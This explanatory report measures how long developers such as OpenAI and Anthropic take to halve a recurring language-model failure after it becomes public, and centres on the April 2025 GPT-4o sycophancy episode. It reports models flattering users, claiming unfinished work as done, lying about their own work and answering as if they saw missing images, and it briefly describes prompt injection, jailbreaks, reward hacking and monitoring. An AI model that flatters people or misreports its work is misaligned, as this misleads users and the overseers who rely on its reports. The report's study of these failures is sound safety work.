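# How long AI developers take to reduce a language-model failure after it is discovered

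## How language models are released, tested and corrected

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Their developers release a new version every few months, and people regularly find that it repeatedly misbehaves, for example by flattering users or reporting work it never did. The developer then usually tries to train the behaviour out of a later version.

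OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. When a user asked about a missing image, o3 tended to answer as though it could see one. OpenAI measured this by deleting every chart from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, while its successor, GPT-5 Thinking, released on 7 August 2025, did so 9% of the time.

How long does a reduction like that take, and is it getting faster? The delay matters because people keep using the faulty model in the meantime. The 113 days between those two releases are only a rough guide, because the delay should be counted from when the failure becomes public knowledge, which may not be the day the model is released.

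### What counts as one failure

A failure class is a recurring kind of unwanted behaviour that somebody can describe and count. How broadly researchers define the class can by itself determine the result they get. "Dishonesty" is a very broad class. A narrow one is "claims to have run code that it did not run", which a checker can count by comparing the model's claims with the log of what it did.

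Claude Sonnet 5.5, from September 2026, shows the trouble with the broad version. Anthropic (2026) compared the model with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5, in about 4,100 simulated sessions and reported the results on its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its safety tests. Another AI model reviewed the sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as lying, flattery and claiming to have finished an unfinished task. Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of them and about the same on the eighth, dodging questions about sensitive political or social topics. But on MASK, a public test that pressures a model to say things it believes to be false, Sonnet 5.5 said such things more often than Sonnet 5. It also gave slightly more wrong answers to factual questions, though it gave more right answers too.

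There is a good answer to whether Anthropic reduced false claims of finished work between the two models, but not to whether it reduced dishonesty. Using narrow classes of failure also has a risk, because a developer can eliminate one form of a behaviour while a closely related form continues under another name.

### Post-training, and how it produces a fix

A language model begins as a base model, produced by a first, very large round of training on text. Post-training follows and shapes how the model behaves. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's post-training procedure. Trainers first train the base model on a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the trainers adjust the model to make responses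 like the higher-rated ones more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, including whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

A developer fixes a failure by changing what earns a high rating. For the missing-image problem, OpenAI removed important content from user requests during training and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. This training closely resembles the test with the deleted charts, so some of the fall from 87% to 9% may reflect practice at that kind of question. For flattery, OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal.

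The same training can also cause failures. If the grader is fallible, it sometimes rewards a confident bluff as much as a real solution, and training then makes bluffing more likely. OpenAI gives this as one source of deception in its reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering.

Developers test models before release, but such failures still get through. OpenAI says that in spring 2025 it routinely used automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with staff, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. The tests that could stop a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Tests for made-up facts and deception were used more to track progress, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. After the GPT-4o episode of April 2025, it committed to holding back launches over these kinds of behaviour too.

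Some failures never reach the public. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 during training, and its specialists reported their findings to the fine-tuning team. A problem that Anthropic fixes at that stage has no public discovery date, so the delay between discovery and correction can be measured only for failures that the developer's own checks missed or that the developer knew about and released anyway.

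### Four kinds of fix

After a failure reaches users, a developer can withdraw the update that caused it, change the system prompt, add a filter around the model, or retrain. These are listed roughly from fastest to slowest, although changing the prompt is sometimes faster than withdrawing the update.

**Withdrawing an update** puts an earlier version back into service. OpenAI finished rolling out a more flattering version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record another withdrawal in June 2025. Automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags after the release of a new snapshot of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and OpenAI withdrew the snapshot less than a week after deploying it. Withdrawal brings back the older version with all its faults, so it removes only failures that the update introduced,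 not those present since the model's launch.

**Changing the system prompt** means rewriting the standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation. This doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt late on Sunday 27 April 2025, before the rollback began. OpenAI says prompts are easy to change but have less effect than post-training.

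A system prompt can change a model's behavior considerably. Anthropic tests political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests that ask for the same thing from opposite sides. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 86.2% with no added instructions and 95.7% with the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. The prompt cut the shortfall from a perfect score by more than two-thirds, but businesses that build on the model without it don't get that improvement. Sonnet 5.5, a newly trained model, scored 97.9% without a system prompt.

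**Adding a filter** puts a separate system around the model to block certain requests or answers, or to send them elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of clearly harmful requests on its own and 98.76% with extra safeguards, a difference within the margin of error. The safeguards did block every harmful response to the biology prompts, which were their main target. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Because the filter is separate, a developer can also release one model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share an underlying model, and Fable is the one with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards for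 general use.

Filters are suited to content that a second system can recognise from the output alone. A false report that a test passed reads the same as a true one, so a monitor has to check what the model did as well as what it wrote. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began monitoring all of the model's external tool use for misaligned behaviour, which took significant computing power. It still treated aligning the model itself as the main way to prevent such behaviour.

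Developers can also reroute conversations to another model as a temporary fix. During 2025, when a user showed acute distress, OpenAI sent the conversation to one of its reasoning models. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast chat model, to handle these conversations equally well, and began sending them there instead.

**Retraining** is the slow option and the only one of the four that changes the model. Developers can do it without waiting for a new generation. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT, each with new post-training. But developers bundle many changes into one update, so outsiders can rarely tell which correction reduced a particular failure, and the update can make other behavior worse. For example, the fast version of GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o but worse, by a statistically significant margin, at declining requests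 for threatening hate speech.

Retraining also does not help anyone who stays on the old model. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026 and scheduled the removal of o3 for 26 August 2026, more than a year after GPT-5 Thinking came out.

### System cards

A system card is the report on safety tests and their results that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.6 card as a detailed account of its work to understand and reduce the model's risks before deployment. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is more than 120 pages long and covers harmful requests, reward hacking (passing a task's literal test while defeating its purpose) and, for the first time at Anthropic, a broad assessment of misalignment. In *Model reporting and information sharing*, a statement from the time of Claude 2, Anthropic promised to publish a card with every future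 release.

Cards often give results for the old and new models on the same test, and both results are needed to show that a failure has halved. Release notes are no substitute. On 16 March 2026, thirteen days after launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI updated it to reduce teaser-style phrasing, such as hinting at one more tip. That may be one of the fastest corrections on record, but OpenAI's note gives no rate before or after the update, so it cannot count as a measured reduction. Outside researchers can run their own comparisons only while both models remain available. Anthropic acknowledges in *Model deprecations* that retiring models takes away researchers' access for comparative studies, and it removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its API on 19 February 2026.

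These numbers have limitations. Developers test their own models, usually with another language model as the grader. When OpenAI had people check its factuality grader for GPT-5, they agreed with it 75% of the time. An older model's score can also change from one card to the next because, as OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.6 card, it compares against recent snapshots of earlier models, not the versions it first tested. Anthropic had to correct its published results for Claude 4 on a set of impossible coding tasks. Developers also retire tests. OpenAI announced in the GPT-5 card that it would soon stop publishing its standard test of forbidden content because recent models scored close to perfectly on it. Once a developer drops a test, readers can no longer use it to compare new models with earlier ones.

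### The releases, by line

A release line is a series of models in which each replaces the one before for the same use. OpenAI described two lines in its GPT-5 system card, where the fast GPT-5 model succeeds GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking succeeds o3. Since GPT-5.6, the number in an OpenAI model's name has indicated its generation, and a name such as Sol has indicated a tier that continues across generations, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*. Anthropic has identified its lines by name throughout.

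| Release line | Model | Release date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, fast chat models | GPT-4o, April update | 25 April 2025 (rollback from 28 April) |
| | GPT-5 main, or GPT-5 Instant | 7 August 2025 |
| | GPT-5.1 Instant | by 19 November 2025 |
| | GPT-5.2 Instant | by 22 January 2026 |
| | GPT-5.3 Instant | 3 March 2026 |
| | GPT-5.5 Instant | by 28 May 2026 |
| OpenAI, reasoning models | o3 | 16 April 2025 |
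| | GPT-5 Thinking | 7 August 2025 |
| | GPT-5.1 Thinking | by 19 November 2025 |
| | GPT-5.2 Thinking | by 10 January 2026 |
| | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 in ChatGPT, after a limited release |
| | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol | between September and mid-November 2026 |
| | GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 |
| OpenAI, Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026, to selected organisations first |
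| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September 2026 |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 |
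| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 |
| Anthropic, Mythos and Fable | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 (system card, no general release) |
| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 (access suspended 12 June to 1 July) |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 |
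| | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 |

Most of the exact dates come from OpenAI's release notes and Anthropic's *Release notes*. OpenAI's notes have no launch entry for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, and "by" marks the date of the earliest note that shows the model, or another model of the same generation, already in use. A few dates come from third parties: AI News Today, a timeline, for GPT-5.5; Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, for Astra; the blogger Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, for the two GPT-6.2 models; and *Overview*, a wiki about the Mythos Preview card, for that card. The date in a Claude model's technical name is not a reliable indication of its release date. For example, the name of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, contains 1 October 2025, but the model came out on 15 October.

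Model lines are less separate than they look in a table. Astra had no predecessor in its own line, so OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol, and a failure first documented in Sol may next be measured in Astra. Releases also became more frequent towards the end of the period, which alone could make fixes look faster when measured in days.

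## How to measure the time from discovery to reduction

The lag is the time from a failure's discovery to its first measured reduction. It comes in two units:

- **Lag in days** = release date of the first model with a measured reduction − discovery date
- **Lag in releases** = number of models in the same release line that came out after the discovery date, up to and including the first with a measured reduction

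A measured reduction means that a later model's failure rate is at most half the affected model's on the same test. The comparison is always with the affected model, so two successive falls of 30% amount to a measured reduction (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), though neither would alone.

The lag from discovery to reduction can be measured in days, which shows how long users were exposed to the failure, or in releases, which shows how many chances the developer had to fix it. If a developer moves from a release every two months to one every month and still needs two releases to reduce a failure, the lag halves in days but stays the same in releases.

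A count of releases includes a model that comes out three days after the first report, although the developer had almost certainly finished training it by then. Version numbers can also mislead, because developers can skip them. There is no GPT-5.3 Thinking, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), so the step from GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking is one release.

### When the clock starts

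The measurement could start when the failure first occurs, when the developer first sees a sign of it internally, when someone first reports it publicly, or when the developer acknowledges it.

The discovery date is the day somebody first publicly documents the failure in a named model, because anyone can check that date. If the developer describes the failure in the system card at launch, the discovery date is launch day. We can't use the first occurrence because nobody can observe it in a model with millions of users. Outsiders learn when the developer first saw signs of the failure internally only if the developer publishes that date, so using it would give candid developers longer lags than secretive ones. Using the date the developer acknowledged the failure would let it shorten its lag by admitting the problem late.

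Researchers who study software flaws also count from roughly the first public report. Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Life of CVEs*, studied flaws listed in CVE, a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. They could not observe at scale when a flaw entered the code or when somebody discovered it, so they counted from the earliest public trace, which was either the catalogue entry or the first code change that mentioned the flaw's catalogue number. Counting from a public trace understates how long a flaw existed, and the same is true of language-model failures.

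People who find a security flaw in software often keep the details secret until a patch is ready. Of about 62,800 repairs that Przymus and colleagues analysed, about 22,800 came during such an embargo, before the flaw was public. By contrast, someone who notices a chatbot flattering them has little reason to delay telling others, so the developer usually has no time to work on the problem before it becomes public, unless it already knew.

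The public date also depends on how many people are looking. Users will probably catch a failure in a popular chatbot sooner than the same failure in an obscure one, which will make the popular chatbot's lag look longer.

### When it stops

The simplest end date is the day the developer ships a fix, but the fix may not work. A lower failure rate on the same test before and after the fix is better evidence. A lower failure rate in production traffic, meaning real conversations with the deployed model, is closer to what users experience.

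In this report, the measured period ends when the developer releases the first model with a lower failure rate on a fixed test. Failure rates in production traffic would be a better measure, but developers don't publish them consistently. The closest substitute is OpenAI's deployment simulation, in which OpenAI takes past conversations from users who allow this use of their data, has the new model rewrite the last answer, and labels the results automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses this method to forecast that 8.6 in every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break the company's harassment policy.

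When OpenAI runs the old and new models on the same conversations, the simulation counts as a test of both and can mark the end of the measured time. But the method is still new. OpenAI described it as a pilot in March 2026, and by July it had changed the procedure so much that it could not fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened.

Most published failure rates come from tests that are harder than ordinary use. OpenAI builds its main tests of forbidden content around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A fall from 12% to 6% on such a test therefore doesn't mean that 6% of users still meet the failure. The useful figure is the ratio between the two models' rates, though it can also mislead if the new model recognises the test or the grader misses failures.

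Some reductions don't last, so this report also gives the time to a lasting reduction wherever there are enough releases. A lasting reduction is a measured reduction that still holds in the next two measured releases of the line. Przymus and colleagues handled a similar problem by measuring up to the last code change that mentioned the flaw, so a repair that took several attempts ended with the final one. Model developers don't label their training changes that way, so this report relies on later test results instead.

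### A worked example

Suppose that a new model fails 12% of the time on some test and that somebody documents the failure on the day of release. Six successors follow, 60 days apart. (The numbers are invented.)

| Successor | Days since discovery | Failure rate | Fall from 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 9% | 25% |
| 2 | 120 | 5% | 58% |
| 3 | 180 | 8% | 33% |
| 4 | 240 | 4% | 67% |
| 5 | 300 | 3% | 75% |
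| 6 | 360 | 3% | 75% |

Half of 12% is 6%, and the second successor is the first to fall below that, so the lag is 120 days, or 2 releases. The third successor rises back to 8%, which is a relapse. The fourth falls to 4% and the next two are both at 3%, so the lasting reduction comes after 240 days, or 4 releases.

Nobody could have confirmed on day 240 that the reduction would last, because that takes two more releases. If a failure's rate first halved in a developer's newest model, that reduction cannot be confirmed as lasting yet either.

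A missing test result can lengthen this lag but never shorten it. If the developer had never tested the second successor, the first measured reduction would have come with the fourth successor, and the lag would have doubled to 240 days.

### Why one half

The threshold of one half is arbitrary, and the choice greatly affects the measured lag. If a 25% reduction is enough, the first successor in the example qualifies, so the lag is 60 days. The later rise to 8% would not change this, since 8% is still a third below the original 12%. If a 90% reduction is required, a model would have to fail 1.2% of the time or less. None of the six models does, so the failure would still be open after 360 days.

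The same thing happens with real results. OpenAI published scores for how well several reasoning models resist prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material a model reads while working, such as a web page, to make it disobey its user. The tests covered injections in search results and function calls (requests a model sends to other software). Subtracting the scores from 100% gives failure rates of 57.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, 43.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 30.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 9.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

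The first release after GPT-5.1 Thinking barely meets the 25% reduction threshold. GPT-5.4 Thinking narrowly misses the 50% threshold, which would require a result of 28.9%. The first measured reduction of at least half came with GPT-5.6 Sol, four releases after GPT-5.1 Thinking. GPT-5.5 may have reached that threshold one release and 77 days earlier, but OpenAI gave no result for it. No model in the line has reached a 90% reduction.

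The main argument against 25% is that a fall of that size can easily happen by chance. On a test with 300 prompts, a rate of 12% means 36 failures. Chance could well explain a drop to 27 failures in the next model, but a drop to 18 would be hard to explain that way. Measurement error can also be larger than a 25% fall. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with the model's real traffic, the rates of misaligned behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, while a 25% fall is a factor of only 1.33. Comparing two simulations removes some of that error, but probably not all.

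A 90% threshold would exclude improvements that most people would call large. GPT-5 Thinking reduced o3's missing-image problem by 89.7%, which would just miss. The threshold also requires very large tests when failures are rare. If a model's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, a test of 1,000 prompts will produce only about one failure, too few to estimate the new rate reliably.

Requiring the failure rate to fall by half ignores how high it was at the start. A model that goes from 60% to 30% meets this threshold, although it still fails almost a third of the time. Reports of the lag should therefore always include the failure rates before and after the reduction.

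### Scores from different system cards

The failure rate in last year's system card usually can't be compared with the rate in this year's, and developers warn against doing so. OpenAI explains in the GPT-5.6 card that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare the scores in its table of forbidden-content results with scores from elsewhere. In the same card, OpenAI merged its hate and harassment tests into one. The card's severity levels for misbehaviour in coding sessions resemble those in earlier cards but are not directly comparable with them.

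HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, shows how much a model's score can differ between reports. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 40.1% on the hard version. In July, it reported 30.3% for the same model and 31.1% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol on the test of the same name, before adjusting for the length of answers. Comparing Sol's July score with GPT-5.4's March score would suggest that the newer model was 9 points worse, although the July scores put it slightly ahead.

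Google's published results are harder still to use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) warns that its results are not directly comparable with those in previous Gemini cards because the evaluations have been improved. It also gives only the difference from the previous model. Violations on the multilingual safety test fell by 5.45 percentage points from Gemini 3.5 Flash. That is at least a halving if the old rate was 10.9% or lower, but a much smaller improvement if it was, say, 40%. Readers cannot apply the definition without the old rate.

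Anthropic's failure rates are often hard to compare because the mix of tasks differs. For its card on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic counted how often models lied about their own work during reinforcement learning. It flagged Claude Opus 4.6 for lying in 0.59% of episodes on a set of tasks that several models shared, but in only about 0.45% of episodes across all of its training tasks. The same model, judged by the same grader, therefore appears to improve by almost a quarter when the tasks change. For this reason, Anthropic treats the shared tasks as the fairer comparison.

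Anthropic's behavioural audit, the large set of simulated sessions described earlier, scores each session on several dozen scales that run up to 10. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models. They can show that a newer model behaves better, but a halved average score is not by itself a measured reduction, because the failures may have become milder without becoming less frequent.

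Developers can change a test and still compare results over time if they run older models on the new version. Before launching GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI replaced its test of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model around its safety rules, with a harder one based on long conversations. It also ran the new test on GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking, so readers can see that most of the improvement came between those two models. By contrast, it announced that it would drop two tests of whether a monitor can spot misbehaviour from a model's chain of thought until it had better versions, because it had found that the monitor and the answer grader were often judging different things.

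### Failures that are still open

An open case is a failure with no measured reduction yet. If somebody reported it 100 days ago, we know only that its lag is more than 100 days.

Leaving out failures that have not yet been reduced makes the average time too low, because the slowest fixes are the most likely to be unfinished. *Survival in Application Security*, a post by the security research firm Cyentia, gives a simple example. Of ten flaws, programmers fix two after a week, and the other eight are still open after a month. Averaging only the fixed flaws gives a time of one week.

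In a separate example based on real data, Cyentia took 1,000 vulnerabilities, 250 of which were still open. The closed ones had taken an average of 70 days to close. Counting each open one as closed on the day of the last check raised the average to 108 days, which is still too low. The true average can't be calculated because some of the longest-lasting vulnerabilities have no end date.

Leaving out slow cases can make published times much shorter. Przymus and colleagues report a median of 34 days to fix a software flaw, but they kept only fixes that took less than a year, about 62,800 of 97,700 cases. If all the others took longer than a year, the median for the whole set would be somewhat under 150 days.

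The bias especially distorts trends. A failure discovered three months ago can be on a list of fixed failures only if the fix took less than three months. Recently discovered failures on such a list will therefore seem to have been fixed quickly, even if developers have not become any faster.

A survival curve avoids this by keeping the open cases in. It gives the share of failures that are still unreduced after any number of days. The usual way to draw one is the Kaplan-Meier estimate. The curve starts at 100%. Each time a failure gets its measured reduction, the curve drops by this rule:

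new share = old share × (1 − d/n)

Here n is the number of failures still open and under observation just before that day, and d is the number reduced that day. A failure that is still open when its observation ends counts towards n until then, and removing it does not lower the curve.

In an invented example of five failures, three have a measured reduction 60, 120 and 200 days after discovery. The other two have no measured reduction yet, after 100 and 300 days.

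| Day | Event | Under observation just before | Share still unreduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Reduction | 5 | 100% × 4/5 = 80% |
| 100 | Open case leaves | 4 | 80% |
| 120 | Reduction | 3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 200 | Reduction | 2 | 53% × 1/2 = 27% |
| 300 | Open case leaves | 1 | 27% |

The median lag is the time when the curve first reaches 50% or less, here 200 days. The three closed cases alone have a median of 120 days and an average of 127. The curve doesn't give an average lag because it never reaches zero.

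Even the median doesn't show how widely the times vary. Of the 6.3 million software flaws that Cyentia analysed, programmers closed a quarter within 21 days, half within 121 and three quarters within 472. In a small sample, a single failure can also change the median a lot. If developers reduce the failure that was open at 100 days on day 110, the median in the example falls from 200 days to 120.

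The method also assumes that open cases are as likely to be reduced as other failures of the same age. This is reasonable when a case is open only because somebody reported it recently, but more doubtful when the developer has stopped running the test. The curve will overstate the time to reduction if developers mostly drop tests that their models are about to pass, and understate it if they mostly drop tests that their models do badly on.

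## Sycophancy in GPT-4o and the choice of a starting date

In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter its users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had trained specifically to be less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flatter, agree with or validate users at the expense of truth or of their own interests. The delay was three days, 104 days or more than two and a half years, depending on which start and end dates are used.

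### The episode

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. In its release note that Friday, OpenAI listed better timing for saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and subtle changes to make the model more proactive.

OpenAI later said that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they could tell something was wrong. Fortune reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted on X that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began the rollback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the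 episode.

The prompt change was a stopgap. Former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin argued that prompting alone could not easily undo the problem because fine-tuning had built the flattery into the model's weights, the AI news site The Decoder (2025) reported. The rollback restored the weights of an earlier version, which also had sycophancy issues, according to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting. OpenAI said the restored version was more balanced but gave no failure rate for either version, so the published figures do not show whether the rollback halved the rate of sycophancy. OpenAI therefore took three days to start withdrawing a bad update, which is not necessarily the time it took to halve the failure.

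### Why the update made the model flatter people

In its first statement, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. In its second, on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

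A reward signal shapes the model more when it has more weight in the overall rating. OpenAI believes that its primary signal had been limiting sycophancy and that the changes together weakened that signal's influence. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably also pushed the model towards flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose an honest answer gets 0.7 from the main signal and 0.5 from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, while a flattering answer gets 0.4 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up 10% of the overall rating, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.45. If it makes up 50%, the honest answer scores 0.60 and the flattering one 0.65.

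OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not attribute the sycophancy to any single change. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory broadly increased it.

The account fits a 2023 finding by Sharma and colleagues that people, and the models that developers train to predict people's preferences, often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer. Many researchers concluded that sycophancy originates in training on human preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested that conclusion in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models, using the copies that the developers had published from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference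 training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

This doesn't refute OpenAI's explanation, which was about why one version of GPT-4o was worse than the version before it. Yang and colleagues studied where the underlying tendency comes from, in models with at most 8 billion parameters. But if much of the tendency is present before preference training begins, withdrawing an update that overdid the rewards removes only the sycophancy that the update added.

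### Why OpenAI's tests did not stop the launch

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec, its public statement of how models should behave, already discouraged it. The results of its automated tests generally looked good, as did those of the A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the test results over the testers' impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

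The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the training. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-up would score well even if it was sycophantic.

Accounts differ on how clearly testers warned OpenAI. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers worried more about changes in tone and style. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, reported a different account. According to The Decoder, the team responsible for the model's tone found the candidate version, known internally as HH, too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management went ahead because users in the A/B test came back more often. Slashdot's *How OpenAI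 Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a similar account from the newspaper.

According to both accounts, some staff had doubts, but favourable user data outweighed them. If the newspaper's version is right, OpenAI knew about the failure, and was calling it sycophancy, before any user saw the update. In that case, counting from when the developer knew would put the starting date before 24 April.

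### How the starting date changes the lag

The table shows the time from each of several possible starting dates to the start of the rollback on 28 April 2025 and to the release of GPT-5 on 7 August.

| Starting point | Date | Time to rollback | Time to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues measure sycophancy in language models | December 2022 | about 28 months | about 32 months |
| Sharma and colleagues find it across deployed assistants | October 2023 | about 18 months | about 22 months |
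| OpenAI releases the previous GPT-4o update | 27 March 2025 | 32 days | 133 days |
| The April update reaches all users | 25 April 2025 | 3 days | 104 days |
| Altman acknowledges the problem | 27 April 2025 | 1 day | 102 days |

For the flattery that the April update introduced, 25 April is the sensible starting date. Nobody outside the company's trials could have documented it much before then, and Altman's post shows it was public knowledge by Sunday 27 April. Any starting date in that range gives a lag of 102 to 105 days.

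There is a decent case for starting in March. Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates, not just the latest. Al-Sibai, a reporter at the news site Futurism, wrote that users had been complaining for weeks before Altman responded. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the New York Times article, reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. But the emails were private, and "weeks" is too vague to give a date. If a clear public description of the flattery from late March were found, the lag would be about a month longer.

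Perez and colleagues showed in 2022 that chat models repeat the views a user has just stated, and Sharma and colleagues later showed that the problem was widespread in assistants already on the market. GPT-4o only reached ChatGPT in May 2024, so counting its lag from 2022 would include more than a year in which the model wasn't available. The research dates are more useful for judging how prepared OpenAI was. Eighteen months after researchers had found sycophancy across deployed assistants, OpenAI still launched updates without testing for it.

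Sycophancy in the broad sense remains unsolved in some models. Yang and colleagues used Perez's questions, which describe a user's background and beliefs and then ask the model to take a side. The finished versions of their three open models sided with the user 91.7% to 93.5% of the time.

The lag is simpler to count in releases. On 29 April OpenAI said it was working on further improvements to GPT-4o, but its release notes list only one GPT-4o change between then and August, a 12 May revision to the instructions for calling the image generator. OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT on 14 May, but as a coding specialist that users could choose alongside GPT-4o. GPT-4o's first successor was therefore the fast version of GPT-5, and the lag was one release.

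OpenAI's update notes may be incomplete. The company conceded that its note on the April update had said too little. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that the same OpenAI model endpoint completely reversed its behaviour between two tests two months apart. An unannounced change to GPT-4o between May and August would affect the lag in days only if it halved the sycophancy.

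### What GPT-5 changed

OpenAI used sycophancy scores as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5, and it reported results from an offline test and an online measurement. The offline test used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a sycophantic answer. The online measurement used a random sample of responses to real users during early A/B tests.

| Measurement | GPT-4o | GPT-5 main | GPT-5 Thinking |
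|---|---|---|---|
| Offline score (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| Online prevalence, free users | baseline | 69% lower | not given |
| Online prevalence, paid users | baseline | 75% lower | not given |

The offline sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's for GPT-5 main, its direct successor, and 72% lower for GPT-5 Thinking. The score reflects the level of sycophancy, so part of the drop may be due to milder rather than less frequent flattery. The online figures are better evidence for a measured reduction because they show how prevalent sycophancy was in messages from real users. Both online figures are well past the one-half threshold, although OpenAI called them preliminary.

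This comparison used the most recent version of GPT-4o, not the update that OpenAI had withdrawn in April. OpenAI published no score for the withdrawn update, so nobody has compared GPT-5 with the affected model on the same test. However, the withdrawn update is very unlikely to have been less sycophantic than the version OpenAI brought back to replace it. The true reduction was therefore probably larger than the published one, and 104 days is a reasonable figure for the lag.

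OpenAI trained GPT-5 on one set of sycophancy scores and then evaluated it with another. If both sets came from similar graders, part of the measured improvement could reflect the model learning what those graders penalize.

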